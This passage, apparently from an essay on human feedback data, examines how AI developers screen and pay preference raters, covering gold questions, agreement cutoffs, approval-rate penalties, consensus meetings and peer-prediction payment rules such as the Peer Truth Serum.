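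For the experiment, they recruited 90 raters on Prolific and gave each nine pairs of answers to compare, two of which were gold questions. Half the raters got realistic gold questions of the kind just described. For the other half, the same two items contained an explicit instruction, such as to select Response 1 to receive the bonus. All the raters knew they would earn the bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they got the check right.

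| Type of gold question | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Accuracy here means matching the dataset's existing label on the other seven pairs. Liu and colleagues chose only pairs where a reward model gave that label a probability above 90%, and they asked raters which answer was safer, not which they liked better. These choices make the label a sensible standard, but they also mean that the experiment barely tested judgments of taste. Raters could still reasonably disagree. For example, one prompt asked for ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One answer simply refused, while the other suggested options including public-domain works and fair dealing. A careful rater could judge the second answer no more harmful than the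 first.

Raters who passed were more accurate, which is decent evidence that gold questions identify careful people when the answers are clear. The evidence that realistic questions do this better is weaker. With seven pairs per rater, a gap of 11 points is less than one extra correct answer. The two gaps differ by only 4 points, and each comes from comparing those who passed with those who failed in a group of 45. Every rater also had a gold question and the offer of a bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether either made anyone work harder.

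Making gold questions look like ordinary ones can encourage raters to conform, an effect the experiment was not designed to detect. If any question could decide the bonus, a cautious rater has a reason to give the expected answer to all of them. This does no harm on clear questions, where the expected answer is also the honest one, but on the contested questions mixed in with them, the rater's honest answer may differ. With an explicit instruction to select Response 1, the rater learns nothing about which opinions the company favours and can answer the other questions freely.

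### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

A company can also use its own researchers' preferences as the answer key, and OpenAI had practical reasons to do so. In the 2019 project, it asked people to pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, but a researcher and a Scale AI rater did so only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Scale AI's raters agreed with each other 46% of the time. These raters may have been learning the preferences of Scale AI's trusted raters, who had supplied the gold answers, rather than OpenAI's.

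The following year, OpenAI took a much more active part in choosing and training raters, as Stiennon and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. New raters then went through paid training, in which they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and it fired the weakest performers as the project went on. Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are for choices between two summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. But the gap between raters and researchers had closed, which is the best argument for the method. The raters had learned to apply OpenAI's particular idea of a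 good summary, which included accuracy and coverage of the main points.

There is less evidence that strict selection improved the data. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with lower agreement "did not help" the reward model's accuracy. This is informative because the test also depended on agreement with the researchers. To choose between reward models, the team used only labels that it expected to match the researchers' choices about 80% of the time. But the team had already dismissed the worst raters, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with no selection at all.

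For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed raters for a far wider range of prompts, some of them on sensitive subjects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al.) lists four selection criteria: how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, how often they agreed on how to rank several answers to a prompt, how well candidates themselves replied to sensitive prompts, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% for both kinds of agreement, and the final choice was subjective. In the earlier summary project, researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The tasks differed, but if the new one was about as hard, a typical OpenAI researcher might have fallen just short of the cutoff.

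OpenAI wanted to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Testing whether candidates notice a slur is a reasonable way to do that. The ranking test is harder to justify for that purpose, since someone from a group the researchers did not belong to might rank answers differently from them because of the very preferences OpenAI was interested in.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same suppliers without screening them, which let them check whether the screening mattered. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, and the screened ones 72.6%. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 models. So the screening did not produce a more uniform group, and it probably had little effect on the overall result. This is evidence against the worry that OpenAI had selected raters with unusual tastes. But an overall result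 can hide disagreement on contested prompts, which were rare. Only about 1% of the prompts in the comparison data asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% for opinionated content.

### What developers have disclosed since

Meta published a stricter test the following year. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes four tests for prospective raters. One had 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria as well as good marks for two written answers. Another asked candidates to grade and rank answers to 31 questions, and they passed only if they agreed with the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. By the same calculation as before, a rater who shares 90% of those preferences has a 0.81 probability of passing this test, and one who shares 70% has a 0.02 probability.

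Touvron and colleagues say they used the tests to select people for their various data collection tasks. *Decoding Alignment* treats them as tests for people who wrote example answers, since it is unclear whether people who compared answers also took them. If they did, Meta would have turned away nearly everyone whose taste differed from its team's on three questions in ten.

Larger developers have revealed very little since then. *Decoding Alignment*, a survey last updated in September 2025, found no details of how raters were selected for GPT-4 or later OpenAI models, Llama 3 and 4, or any of the Gemma and Qwen models. Anthropic disclosed that for its 2022 project it mainly picked the most prolific workers from a pool that Mechanical Turk had marked as highly qualified, but its reports on Claude 3 and 4 say only that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Commercial secrecy is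 one likely reason. Another is that developers now get much of their preference data from AI models, and some recent reports do not make clear whether the developers used human comparisons.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as standard to screen raters for agreement with each other and with experts, and to keep only those who agree closely with the experts. When companies don't disclose whether they select for agreement, that isn't evidence that they do or that they have stopped.

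### Gold questions with a checkable answer

Requesters should use gold questions only where they can show that one answer is right. If a user asks for a recipe in French and one of the two answers is in English, a rater who prefers the English one has almost certainly not been paying attention. The same is true of a rater who prefers an answer that belongs to a different prompt, as in the Community Alignment project's test items, or one that gets a simple sum wrong. Requesters still have to tell raters that language and correctness count, and should avoid items where the right answer is also the more secular or more cautious one.

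Careful raters seldom fail questions like these, so the requester can set a high pass mark without losing many dissenters. The explanation shown after a wrong answer also does less harm, because it is based on a fact about the text rather than the company's taste.

Passing gold questions shows only that a rater paid attention to the easy questions. A rater can notice that an answer is in the wrong language and then click at random when both answers look acceptable. Raters may also learn to spot the gold questions, especially if there are few of them and they contain glaring errors. Subtler errors help, but if they are too subtle, careful raters start to miss them too.

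To check that people read the contested pairs too, a requester could follow the choice between the two answers to the grieving user with a factual question, such as which answer mentions faith. A-raters and B-raters would give the same reply, so the requester could base payment on that reply alone. A correct reply would not show that the rater had weighed the two answers before choosing, but making the same choice when the pair comes up again would be some evidence of it. An approval rate would not be, because it reflects how earlier requesters judged the rater's work, and some of them may have treated a difference of taste as a mistake.

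## Approval rates, rejection and consensus meetings

A rater who fails gold questions usually loses one project. A rejection can do more harm because it lowers the rater's approval rate, which other requesters check before letting anyone take new work. A rater who prefers Answer B for the grieving user but suspects that the requester expects A may be risking future jobs as well as a few cents. This gives the rater a motive to conform, but evidence that raters act on it is much harder to find.

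### Who decides, and what a rater can do about it

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the requester who bought the work also judged it. A rater could ask the requester to reconsider, but Amazon did not rule on disputes.

Prolific also lets requesters filter people by approval rate, but it gives them less freedom to reject work. The acceptable grounds are mostly signs of carelessness, such as failed attention checks, and an unpopular opinion alone is not enough. Participants who cannot settle a dispute with the requester can take it to Prolific's support staff.

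On some platforms that supply labelled data to AI companies, software judges workers' answers, and the penalty can be a ban. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three that operate in Venezuela, which they call Workerhub, Tasksource and Clickrating. They report that the software shows workers the same item again after some time and treats a different answer as spam. It also checks answers against labels fixed in advance and against other workers' answers, taking the most common one as correct. Miceli and Posada learned about the comparison with other workers from interviews and earlier research on Mechanical Turk, not from the platforms, so the details may be wrong.

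Juan, a Workerhub worker, said that the platform paid every Tuesday and that banned workers lost any earnings since the last payment. He was banned despite a high accuracy score and never found out why. He didn't ask on the platform's chat channel because he believed that asking questions there could lead to a ban. He then opened another account with the same email address, worked for a week and was banned again without pay.

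Newer platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation recruit specialists to train chatbots. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the journalist Tara Milutis reports rates of $150 an hour and more, but describes even the most elite workers as expendable. Little is publicly known about how these platforms judge work or what appeals they allow. High pay does not remove the pressure to give the expected answer, since a rater dropped from a well-paid project loses more income.

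Salaried raters face a different penalty. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom worked or had worked for annotation firms. When a checker rejected their work, they had to redo it the next day, and the redone work did not count towards that day's target. Those who worked late to catch up got no extra pay.

### What one rejection costs

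Suppose a rater has a accepted tasks and r rejected ones, and a requester demands an approval rate of at least t. The rater qualifies if

a / (a + r) ≥ t, which means a ≥ r × t / (1 − t)

A worker therefore needs t/(1 − t) accepted tasks to offset each rejection. The times below are based on an estimate of 140 seconds per task from Kummerfeld's *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021).

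| Required approval rate | Accepted tasks needed to offset one rejection | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 21 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 44 minutes |
| 98% | 49 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 3 hours 51 minutes |

The rater still earns money on those 99 tasks, so the loss is the difference between what they pay and what better tasks would have paid. Kummerfeld cites a median wage on Mechanical Turk of $2.54 an hour, and of $4.14 on tasks that required a minimum number of accepted tasks. If falling below 99% costs a rater that difference, one rejection costs about $6 on top of the lost payment. A 1% chance of rejection then has an expected cost of about 6 cents, more than half the pay for a ten-cent task. A B-rater who thinks answering B adds a 1% risk of rejection, and answering A adds none, has a financial reason to choose A.

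The calculation applies to a rater at the threshold. Someone with 9,950 accepted tasks and 50 rejected ones has an approval rate of 99.5% and could take another 50 rejections before falling below 99%. A newcomer with 99 accepted and one rejected would fall below it with the next rejection. Fear of rejection should therefore be strongest among newcomers and among experienced raters whose approval rates are already close to the threshold.

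A rater who often disagrees with others also reaches the limit on rejections sooner. Suppose that a careful rater's answers differ from the expected ones on 5% of tasks, and that requesters reject a share q of those answers and nothing else. The rater's approval rate settles at 1 − 0.05q. It stays at or above 99% only if q is at most 0.2, which means requesters must accept at least four out of five of the dissenting answers. If they reject all of them, the rate falls to 95%.

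Many requesters also demanded a minimum number of accepted tasks, which raters had to build up on worse-paid work. Kummerfeld found that 5,000 or more was a common requirement. In the Reddit posts he looked at, workers reported that reaching this took anything from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. He calls this full-time effort, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in total. The estimate is rough because it comes from a handful of discussion threads, but it helps explain why a rater might protect an established account, since starting again would mean months of poorly paid work.

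### What raters say about rejection

Raters have complained about rejection for years. In *Taking a HIT* (2016), McInnis and colleagues analysed 437 comments that Mechanical Turk workers had posted about the platform's participation agreement, and identified rejection as a major risk. The workers blamed unfair rejections on badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors and dishonest requesters. They tried to protect themselves by avoiding requesters who were new or had a bad reputation, and by choosing tasks that seemed low-risk.

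When raters avoid risky tasks, a dataset can lose minority judgments even if everyone who answers is honest. If B-raters expect trouble over questions about religion, they may leave those questions to others, and the requester may never notice this self-selection. Raters do turn tasks down. When Kummerfeld offered an unfamiliar language task, 216 people completed it, while 657 opened it and returned it, which carried no penalty. More people returned it in the groups that performed better. He didn't ask why, but the difficulty of the task is a more likely reason than fear of rejection.

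Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) reviewed the literature and surveyed Mechanical Turk workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Workers were frustrated when requesters rejected their work without explanation, and they preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay. They also reported frequently lying on demographic questions, though misstating one's age is different from hiding which of two chatbot answers one prefers.

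More recent evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The report lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their work. It also found that 87% of respondents were regularly given tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. A rater who doesn't know the task or the scoring well has to guess what counts as a good answer, and an obvious guess is the answer most other raters are likely to choose.

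In the same survey, the median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, so many could not easily afford to lose work. A union and an advocacy group have an interest in publicising bad conditions, and a sample of 160 cannot represent the whole workforce. But the argument about conformity does not depend on the exact figures, because raters can fear a penalty even if they are not badly paid.

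### Consensus meetings at GlobalLogic

Some companies ask raters who disagree to talk it over. The best-known account is Varsha Bansal's Guardian article of 11 September 2025, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company that supplies Google with raters. They checked the output of Google's AI products, including its chatbot Gemini. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of whom were former teachers or had advanced degrees.

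One woman, who joined in spring 2024 and was still working there, described the routine on condition of anonymity. She read a prompt and two answers, chose the answer that fitted the guidelines best, and rated it for any violations. Other raters then got the same case. If the ratings differed, the raters held a consensus meeting to clarify the difference. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

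This is one person's testimony, and the article does not mention anyone else confirming it. She gave no figures for how often people changed their ratings, or how often the change corrected a mistake. But she described people changing their answers, while most other testimony is only about pressure. Casilli, whom Bansal interviewed for the article, found the account plausible. He said people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway a group's decision and skew the results.

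Google replied that raters' scores are one of many aggregated data points used to measure how well its systems work, and that the scores do not directly affect its algorithms or models. GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's description is right, a rater who yielded to pressure in a meeting may have distorted an evaluation rather than a preference dataset. That could still matter, because companies use evaluations to decide what to change.

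Noelle-Neumann's theory of silenced opinion applies better to these meetings than to ordinary crowdsourced work, because raters in the meetings have to defend a minority view to a colleague. Time pressure makes it more tempting to give way. Another GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and the company had been laying people off since the start of 2025.

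The effect on the data depends on which raters give way. Suppose GlobalLogic's procedure were applied to the grieving user's pair, with raters reporting their own preferences. Two raters drawn at random from the 140 A-raters and 60 B-raters would disagree about 42% of the time. If each side gave way equally often, A's share of the final answers would stay at 70%. If B-raters gave way in three out of four disputes, A's share would rise to about 80% (0.49 + 0.42 × 0.75). The final ratings would agree perfectly in both cases, so the requester couldn't tell from agreement measured after the meetings whether anyone had been bullied.

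Discussion can help raters catch mistakes. GlobalLogic's raters were applying guidelines, and one of them may have missed a rule or a factual error that the other could point out. Discussion can also bring out local knowledge. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) cites research on hate speech in conflict zones, where raters disagreed on as many as 71% of cases, and argues that local experts need to deliberate to resolve such cases. A company can get these benefits without losing the original judgments if it stores each rater's first answer, the final answer and the reason for any change. It could also let the raters end the meeting without agreeing.

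Some firms try to get raters to agree before they start work. A quality analyst at an Argentine outsourcing company told Miceli and Posada that teams meet at the start of a project to make sure everyone thinks the same way. This makes sense if the raters are going to apply a client's rule, but if the client wanted the raters' own preferences, the meeting would teach them to agree before anyone had recorded an independent answer.

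### Does fear of non-payment change answers?

Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers, make a much broader claim than the GlobalLogic rater did. They write that the threat of non-payment forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural truths and guess what the requester wants. They call this performative alignment, which is essentially conformity.

The size of the review adds little support to the claim about non-payment. Munir and colleagues started with 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them down to 346, first by keyword and then by reading. They grouped these by theme, not by strength of evidence, and cite three of them for the claim. Posada and Wang, who worked on two of those three studies, also co-wrote the review, so it is not independent confirmation of their findings.

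Miceli and Posada come closest to supporting the claim. They analysed 210 instruction documents, tried out tasks themselves, and interviewed 41 data workers according to their text, or 43 according to their table. They found explicit threats in the instructions. One set told raters "We value your individual opinion" and then warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. Raters may well have been unsure which opinions counted as low quality.

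The workers had good reason to take such threats seriously. Those in Venezuela typically earned about $20 a week on the platforms, and they said the national minimum wage was around $1 a month. One of them, Olivia, had diabetes and paid for her own insulin, and the platform was her only source of income. All the platform workers in the study said that algorithms had often banned them from tasks. However, Miceli and Posada found their interviewees through online workers' groups and personal referrals, so these workers may have had more complaints than average.

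Many of these groups shared guides to help members agree with the majority and so keep their accuracy scores high. This is good evidence that some workers tried to match others, but not that they gave up their own judgment to do so. The guides also translated English instructions into Spanish and explained confusing categories, so a worker who followed one may simply have understood the task better.

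Gonzalo, a worker, described a conflict that a guide could not resolve. He said requesters would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and would mark a different answer as wrong. He did not say which answer he gave. The requester had its own definition of hate speech, which made the task largely prescriptive, so applying that definition against his own view would not have been conforming.

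The study by Wang and colleagues is a weaker fit. Most of their 25 annotators labelled images for self-driving cars, for instance by drawing boxes around pedestrians, and many were on fixed salaries. They worried about daily targets and losing their jobs, and several layers of checkers reviewed their work, but few of them risked losing pay over an individual answer. In one case a client rejected labels because annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines did not mention. An annotator objected that the distinction did not matter where a fence kept the car away from the grass, and said that others attributed his objection to laziness. This shows that annotators had little say over the client's rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study how people carried out the tasks, so they did not observe anyone changing an answer.

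The remaining source, *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022), is a qualitative study of low-income women in India who took up crowd work. Its abstract is about obstacles such as needing permission from relatives to do the work. It mentions no comparison between the women's private judgments and the answers they submitted.

The first two studies document pressure to comply, but neither compares what workers believed with what they reported. Munir and colleagues also combine two different situations. Managers at the Argentine firm, where workers had regular salaries, encouraged them to think about what the client might want. Platform workers faced the explicit threats of bans and lost pay. It is reasonable to infer that such threats lead some people to conform, and the shared guides make this more likely, but "forces" is too strong a word for what these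 interviews show. An experiment can test the effect by penalising disagreement for some raters and not for others.

### The requesters' case for rejection

Requesters need some way to refuse bad work. Suppose a task pays 10 cents and takes a careful rater 140 seconds, or about $2.57 an hour. Someone who clicks at random and finishes each task in ten seconds could make $36 an hour if the requester had to pay for all submitted work and there were enough tasks. Honest raters would suffer too, because requesters would run out of money sooner or stop using the platform.

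Some evidence also suggests that approval rates once identified careful workers. Kummerfeld recruited workers in 15 groups, divided by approval rate and number of accepted tasks, and gave them two jobs, one of which was to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word document. Among workers with approval rates below 99%, fewer than a quarter scored at least 80 out of 100. In a follow-up with workers at 99% or above who had at least 1,000 accepted tasks, 60 of 92 did. Because the document had an answer key, the scores are fair evidence of better work.

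In his other task, workers rated how positive or negative pieces of text were, and those with approval rates below 99% again did worse. He scored workers by how close they came to the values in an existing dataset. This makes the result harder to interpret, because high-approval workers may have read more carefully or may have been better at giving the usual answer. The groups were also small, nearly all with 12 to 15 people. Xu and Malkin found in 2025 that requiring an approval rate above 98% no longer did much to keep out suspected AI-written answers on Mechanical Turk.

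The number of accepted tasks had a less consistent effect. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 without much loss of quality. He also recognised that his results might encourage requesters to demand higher approval rates, which would leave raters more exposed to unfair rejections.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Workers who fail screening questions at the start of a task are not paid for answering them. A requester who pays everyone and drops the worst answers afterwards pays for answers that go unused. Kummerfeld favours giving a broad group a short paid task and inviting those who do well to the main one, but warns that this may produce a biased group of raters, especially for subjective tasks.

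Requesters can pay for an answer without using it, though they often treat the two as one decision. If a requester suspects that a B-rater was careless but can't prove it, it can pay, leave the answer out of the main analysis and store it for later checking. The rater's approval rate does not suffer, and the minority view can still be recovered. Rejection is easier to justify when the evidence doesn't depend on the rater's opinion, such as an answer submitted faster than anyone could read the text. The requester should also give the reason, so that an honest rater can correct a misunderstanding. A manager at a Bulgarian outsourcing company told Miceli and Posada that labelling problems come less from laziness than from people misunderstanding the requirements or interpreting things differently.

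### Legal protections

A rater's legal protection depends on where they work and whether the law treats them as an employee. In the United States, the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour does not cover independent contractors, and most crowd workers are classed as contractors. A requester can therefore refuse to pay for an hour's work without breaking minimum wage law, though the platform's contract may limit when it can do so. In 2022, China adopted rules on the algorithms that platforms use to assign work and set pay, rewards and penalties. Wang and colleagues, who discussed a draft of the rules, thought it might cover some annotators, depending on how those annotators were employed.

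The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers online work as well as in-person work such as deliveries, and it applies to platforms based outside the EU if people do the work inside it. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. An employed rater would usually be entitled to a minimum wage, including for time spent on rejected tasks.

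The directive also gives rights to people who remain self-employed. If a platform uses an automated system to make or support a decision to refuse payment or restrict an account, it must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review and should get a reply within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Under these rules, Juan could have demanded to know why Workerhub had banned him.

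These rights have gaps that matter for crowdsourced annotation. They cover platform decisions that involve automated systems, so it is unclear how far they apply when a requester reads an answer and rejects it by hand. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so raters in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait. The directive also does not forbid a requester from rejecting a careful answer because most other raters chose differently. At best, it would let the rater learn the reason and challenge the rejection.

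## Choosing a payment rule: when matching others rewards honesty and when it does not

Requesters can also use a matching payment, which depends on how a rater's answer compares with that of a peer (another rater who judged the same item). This gives raters a reason to read carefully if guessing earns them less. Whether it also gives them a reason to be honest depends on the payment formula and on what they expect their peers to say.

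### What a flat payment rewards

The simplest formula pays a fixed bonus c for a match and nothing for a mismatch. If a rater's own answer is x, and the rater thinks a peer will answer y with probability P(y | x), then

expected bonus for reporting y = c × P(y | x)

When a rater receives a flat payment for matching a peer, they expect to earn the most by giving the answer they think the peer is most likely to give. Their own view matters only as a clue to what the peer will say. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) call a rater's beliefs self-dominant if the rater's own answer is also the one they most expect from a peer. A flat payment rewards honesty when this condition holds. Otherwise, the rater expects to earn more by conforming to the answer they think the peer will give than by reporting their own.

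Suppose a rater is among the 30% who prefer Answer B, the religious reply to the grieving user, and thinks a peer will report B with probability 0.4. If matching the peer pays a bonus of c, the rater expects to earn 0.4c for reporting B and 0.6c for reporting A. With a ten-cent bonus, reporting honestly costs the rater two cents on average.

This B-rater has overestimated B's support, but may have reasoned sensibly. Someone who expects 30% support, based on evidence worth six earlier votes, can count their own preference as a seventh vote: (0.3 × 6 + 1) / 7 = 0.4. Overestimating B's support weakens the incentive to switch to A. A B-rater who estimates B's support at b expects to gain (1 − 2b)c by switching, which is 0.4c if b is the true 0.3, 0.2c if it is 0.4, and nothing if it is 0.5. A B-rater who wrongly believes that most people prefer B expects to earn more by answering honestly.

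B-raters lose this protection with experience. If they can see which of their answers earned the bonus, they will gradually learn that they are in the minority. After the equivalent of 100 votes, the same calculation gives 31/101, or about 0.31, so a payment that did not tempt them at first may tempt them later.

Requesters sometimes compare a rater with the majority of a group instead of with one peer, which strengthens the incentive to conform. A B-rater who knows the true split gains 0.4c on average by switching to A when the comparison is with one randomly chosen peer. The majority of five peers is A about 84% of the time, so the average gain rises to 0.67c when the comparison is with that majority.

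The flat payment works well when careful raters expect to agree. If the effort of doing the task properly is worth γ to the rater, and the rater thinks their own answer is more likely than any other by a margin of at least ε, then Faltings and colleagues show that the bonus c should satisfy c × ε ≥ γ. On a question where a careful rater expects a peer to agree 95% of the time, the margin is 0.9, so a bonus of 3.4 cents covers three cents' worth of effort. The requester doesn't have to know each rater's exact beliefs, and those beliefs can differ. Faltings and colleagues think many crowdsourcing tasks meet the condition, especially those where no answer is much more common than the rest. Clear prescriptive tasks should often meet it too, because a rater who has applied the rule correctly can expect others to have done the same.

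### The ESP game and common knowledge

The ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, is the best-known system that rewards matching. Two players see the same image and type words for it without seeing each other's words. When both have typed the same word, they earn points and the word becomes a label for the image. The game has produced labels for more than a hundred million images. The players share only the picture, so a match is good evidence that the word fits.

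When two players label an image with the same word, their agreement is weaker evidence that the word is the best one than that it fits. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. *Human Computation* (Law and von Ahn, 2011) describes the best strategy as entering common tags that anyone might think of. The game's designers banned frequent words for each image ("taboo words"), and Google's version gave more points for specific labels, but neither fully solved the problem. Restrictions can also backfire. In a game called Categorilla, players had to give an answer starting with a particular letter even if no suitable word existed, and many typed nonsense.

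In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved that when players earn more the closer their answers are, answering from common knowledge is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also showed that honest answers based on private knowledge need not be an equilibrium. A fact is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. For example, when two players label a photo of a dachshund, "dog" may be common knowledge while "dachshund" is not, because only one of them can recognise the breed.

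Two raters judging the grieving user's pair both see the two answers and may share a sense of what most people prefer, but neither knows the other's faith. If both know that answers like A are usually more popular, and each knows that the other knows it, a flat payment for matching gives them a reason to report A whichever answer they prefer.

The loss can also affect plain facts. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example with three possible situations. It fits an expert and a layperson checking a chatbot's answer for errors, where the expert spots every error but can't tell which ones a layperson would notice.

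| The chatbot's answer | Probability | What the expert sees | What the layperson sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is correct | 40% | No error | No obvious error |
| Contains a subtle error | 35% | An error | No obvious error |
| Contains a glaring error | 25% | An error | An error |

An honest layperson who sees no obvious error says "correct", which is right 53% of the time (40 out of 75). An expert who sees an error thinks the layperson has probably missed it, since 35% of answers contain subtle errors and only 25% contain obvious ones. Saying "correct" is therefore more likely to match, so the expert always says it. A layperson who foresees this will do the same, even when the error is obvious. In that case, both raters know the answer is wrong but call it correct and collect the bonus. Neither rater reports any of the errors, which occur in 60% of the answers.

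Real raters may not reason that far ahead, but the expert's knowledge is lost at the first step, as soon as the expert thinks the other person may not have noticed.

### Paying more for rarer answers

A requester can offset the advantage of common answers by paying more for matches on rare ones. Faltings and colleagues call their version the Peer Truth Serum. If R(y) is the usual share of answer y on similar items, then

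bonus for a match on y = c / R(y)

If R is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, a match on A pays 1.43c and a match on B pays 3.33c. The B-rater who thinks a peer will say B with probability 0.4 expects 0.6c/0.7, or 0.86c, for reporting A and 0.4c/0.3, or 1.33c, for reporting B. An A-rater who starts from the same six votes thinks a peer will say A with probability 0.74, and expects 1.06c for reporting A and 0.86c for reporting B. Both raters expect to earn more by reporting honestly.

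This rule requires only that a rater's own answer raises their estimate of that answer's popularity by a larger factor than their estimate of any other answer's popularity. Faltings and colleagues call such beliefs self-predicting. Raters can hold them without thinking they are in the majority. The B-rater's estimate for B rose from 0.3 to 0.4 while the estimate for A fell from 0.7 to 0.6, so the condition holds.

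It holds by a smaller margin as raters learn more about the true split. The next table shows how a B-rater's expected earnings depend on how much evidence supports their initial estimate of 30%.

| Evidence behind the 30% | Estimated chance that a peer says B | Flat payment: report A or B | Peer Truth Serum: report A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | 53% | 0.47c or 0.53c | 0.67c or 1.78c |
| 6 votes | 40% | 0.60c or 0.40c | 0.86c or 1.33c |
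| 100 votes | 31% | 0.69c or 0.31c | 0.99c or 1.02c |
| Certainty | 30% | 0.70c or 0.30c | 1.00c or 1.00c |

If a rater's estimate of the 70/30 split rests on evidence worth 100 votes and c is ten cents, the rater expects to earn a third of a cent more by reporting honestly. A rater who is certain of the split expects the same payment from either report. That is still better than the flat payment, under which the same rater expects to earn 0.4c less by reporting honestly.

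If a payment rule depends only on reports, it cannot make honesty the better choice for both an A-rater and a B-rater who have the same expectations about what everyone else will report. Saying A has the same expected payment for both raters, as does saying B, so the rule cannot favor A for one and B for the other. Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that no rule can guarantee eliciting more than common knowledge without assumptions about what the participants know. Every rule that uses payment to elicit matters of taste relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. Experienced raters who have learned how the crowd votes will do this least.

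### Getting the usual share right

The requester also has to choose R well. In the six-vote example, A-raters estimate B's support at 26% and B-raters estimate it at 40%, and both do best by being honest only if R(B) is between those two figures. If R(B) is 45%, B-raters expect to earn more by saying A. If it is 10%, A-raters expect 2.57c for saying B and 0.83c for saying A, so the majority expects to earn more by misreporting. For raters with 100 votes' worth of evidence, the range for R(B) narrows to between 29.7% and 30.7%.

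Preference data make this harder because "A" and "B" are usually positions on the screen. If the requester shuffles the answers, raters choose each position about half the time, so R is 0.5 for both and the Peer Truth Serum pays a flat 2c for any match. To fix this, the requester would have to sort the answers by content, for instance into secular and religious, and estimate how often raters choose each kind on similar prompts.

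In *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016) propose a rule that also pays less for popular answers and estimates popularity from a large number of similar tasks. The rule allows raters to have almost any beliefs about their own and other people's abilities. The researchers distinguish populations in which everyone forms answers in statistically the same way from those in which people differ in preferences, abilities or effort, such as people rating films. They note that a rule with such weak requirements is impossible in general for the second kind, but offer one for two-answer tasks under an additional assumption about how raters differ. People comparing chatbot answers clearly belong to the second kind.

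Raters can also exploit the large bonus for rare answers. If R is fixed in advance and all 200 raters agree to report B, each earns 3.33c, compared with an average of 1c if everyone is honest. Faltings and colleagues think such coordination is generally difficult but possible when there is a single very unlikely answer. The Venezuelan workers in the previous section, who shared guides on how to match the majority, could have coordinated in the same way. The remedy is to calculate R from the current batch of similar tasks and not publish it. If everyone then reports B throughout, R(B) rises to 1 and the bonus drops to c.

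Raters also may not care about average pay. The honest B-rater in the example expects to earn more than a conformist but to match less often, 40% of the time instead of 60%. If the requester keeps only raters who match often enough, or the rater badly needs a small but reliable income, reporting A may still be the sensible choice. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, looked for rules that reward honesty even when a rater's benefit doesn't rise in proportion to points. They found that no existing rule of this type naturally does so without strong assumptions, and proposed a new one for two-answer tasks.

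### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Instead of estimating R, the requester can ask the raters. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will choose each answer. With many raters, the score has two parts:

answer score = ln(actual share of the rater's answer / average predicted share of that answer)

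prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(rater's predicted share / actual share)

The average in the first formula is a geometric mean. The first part rewards an answer that is more common than the crowd predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

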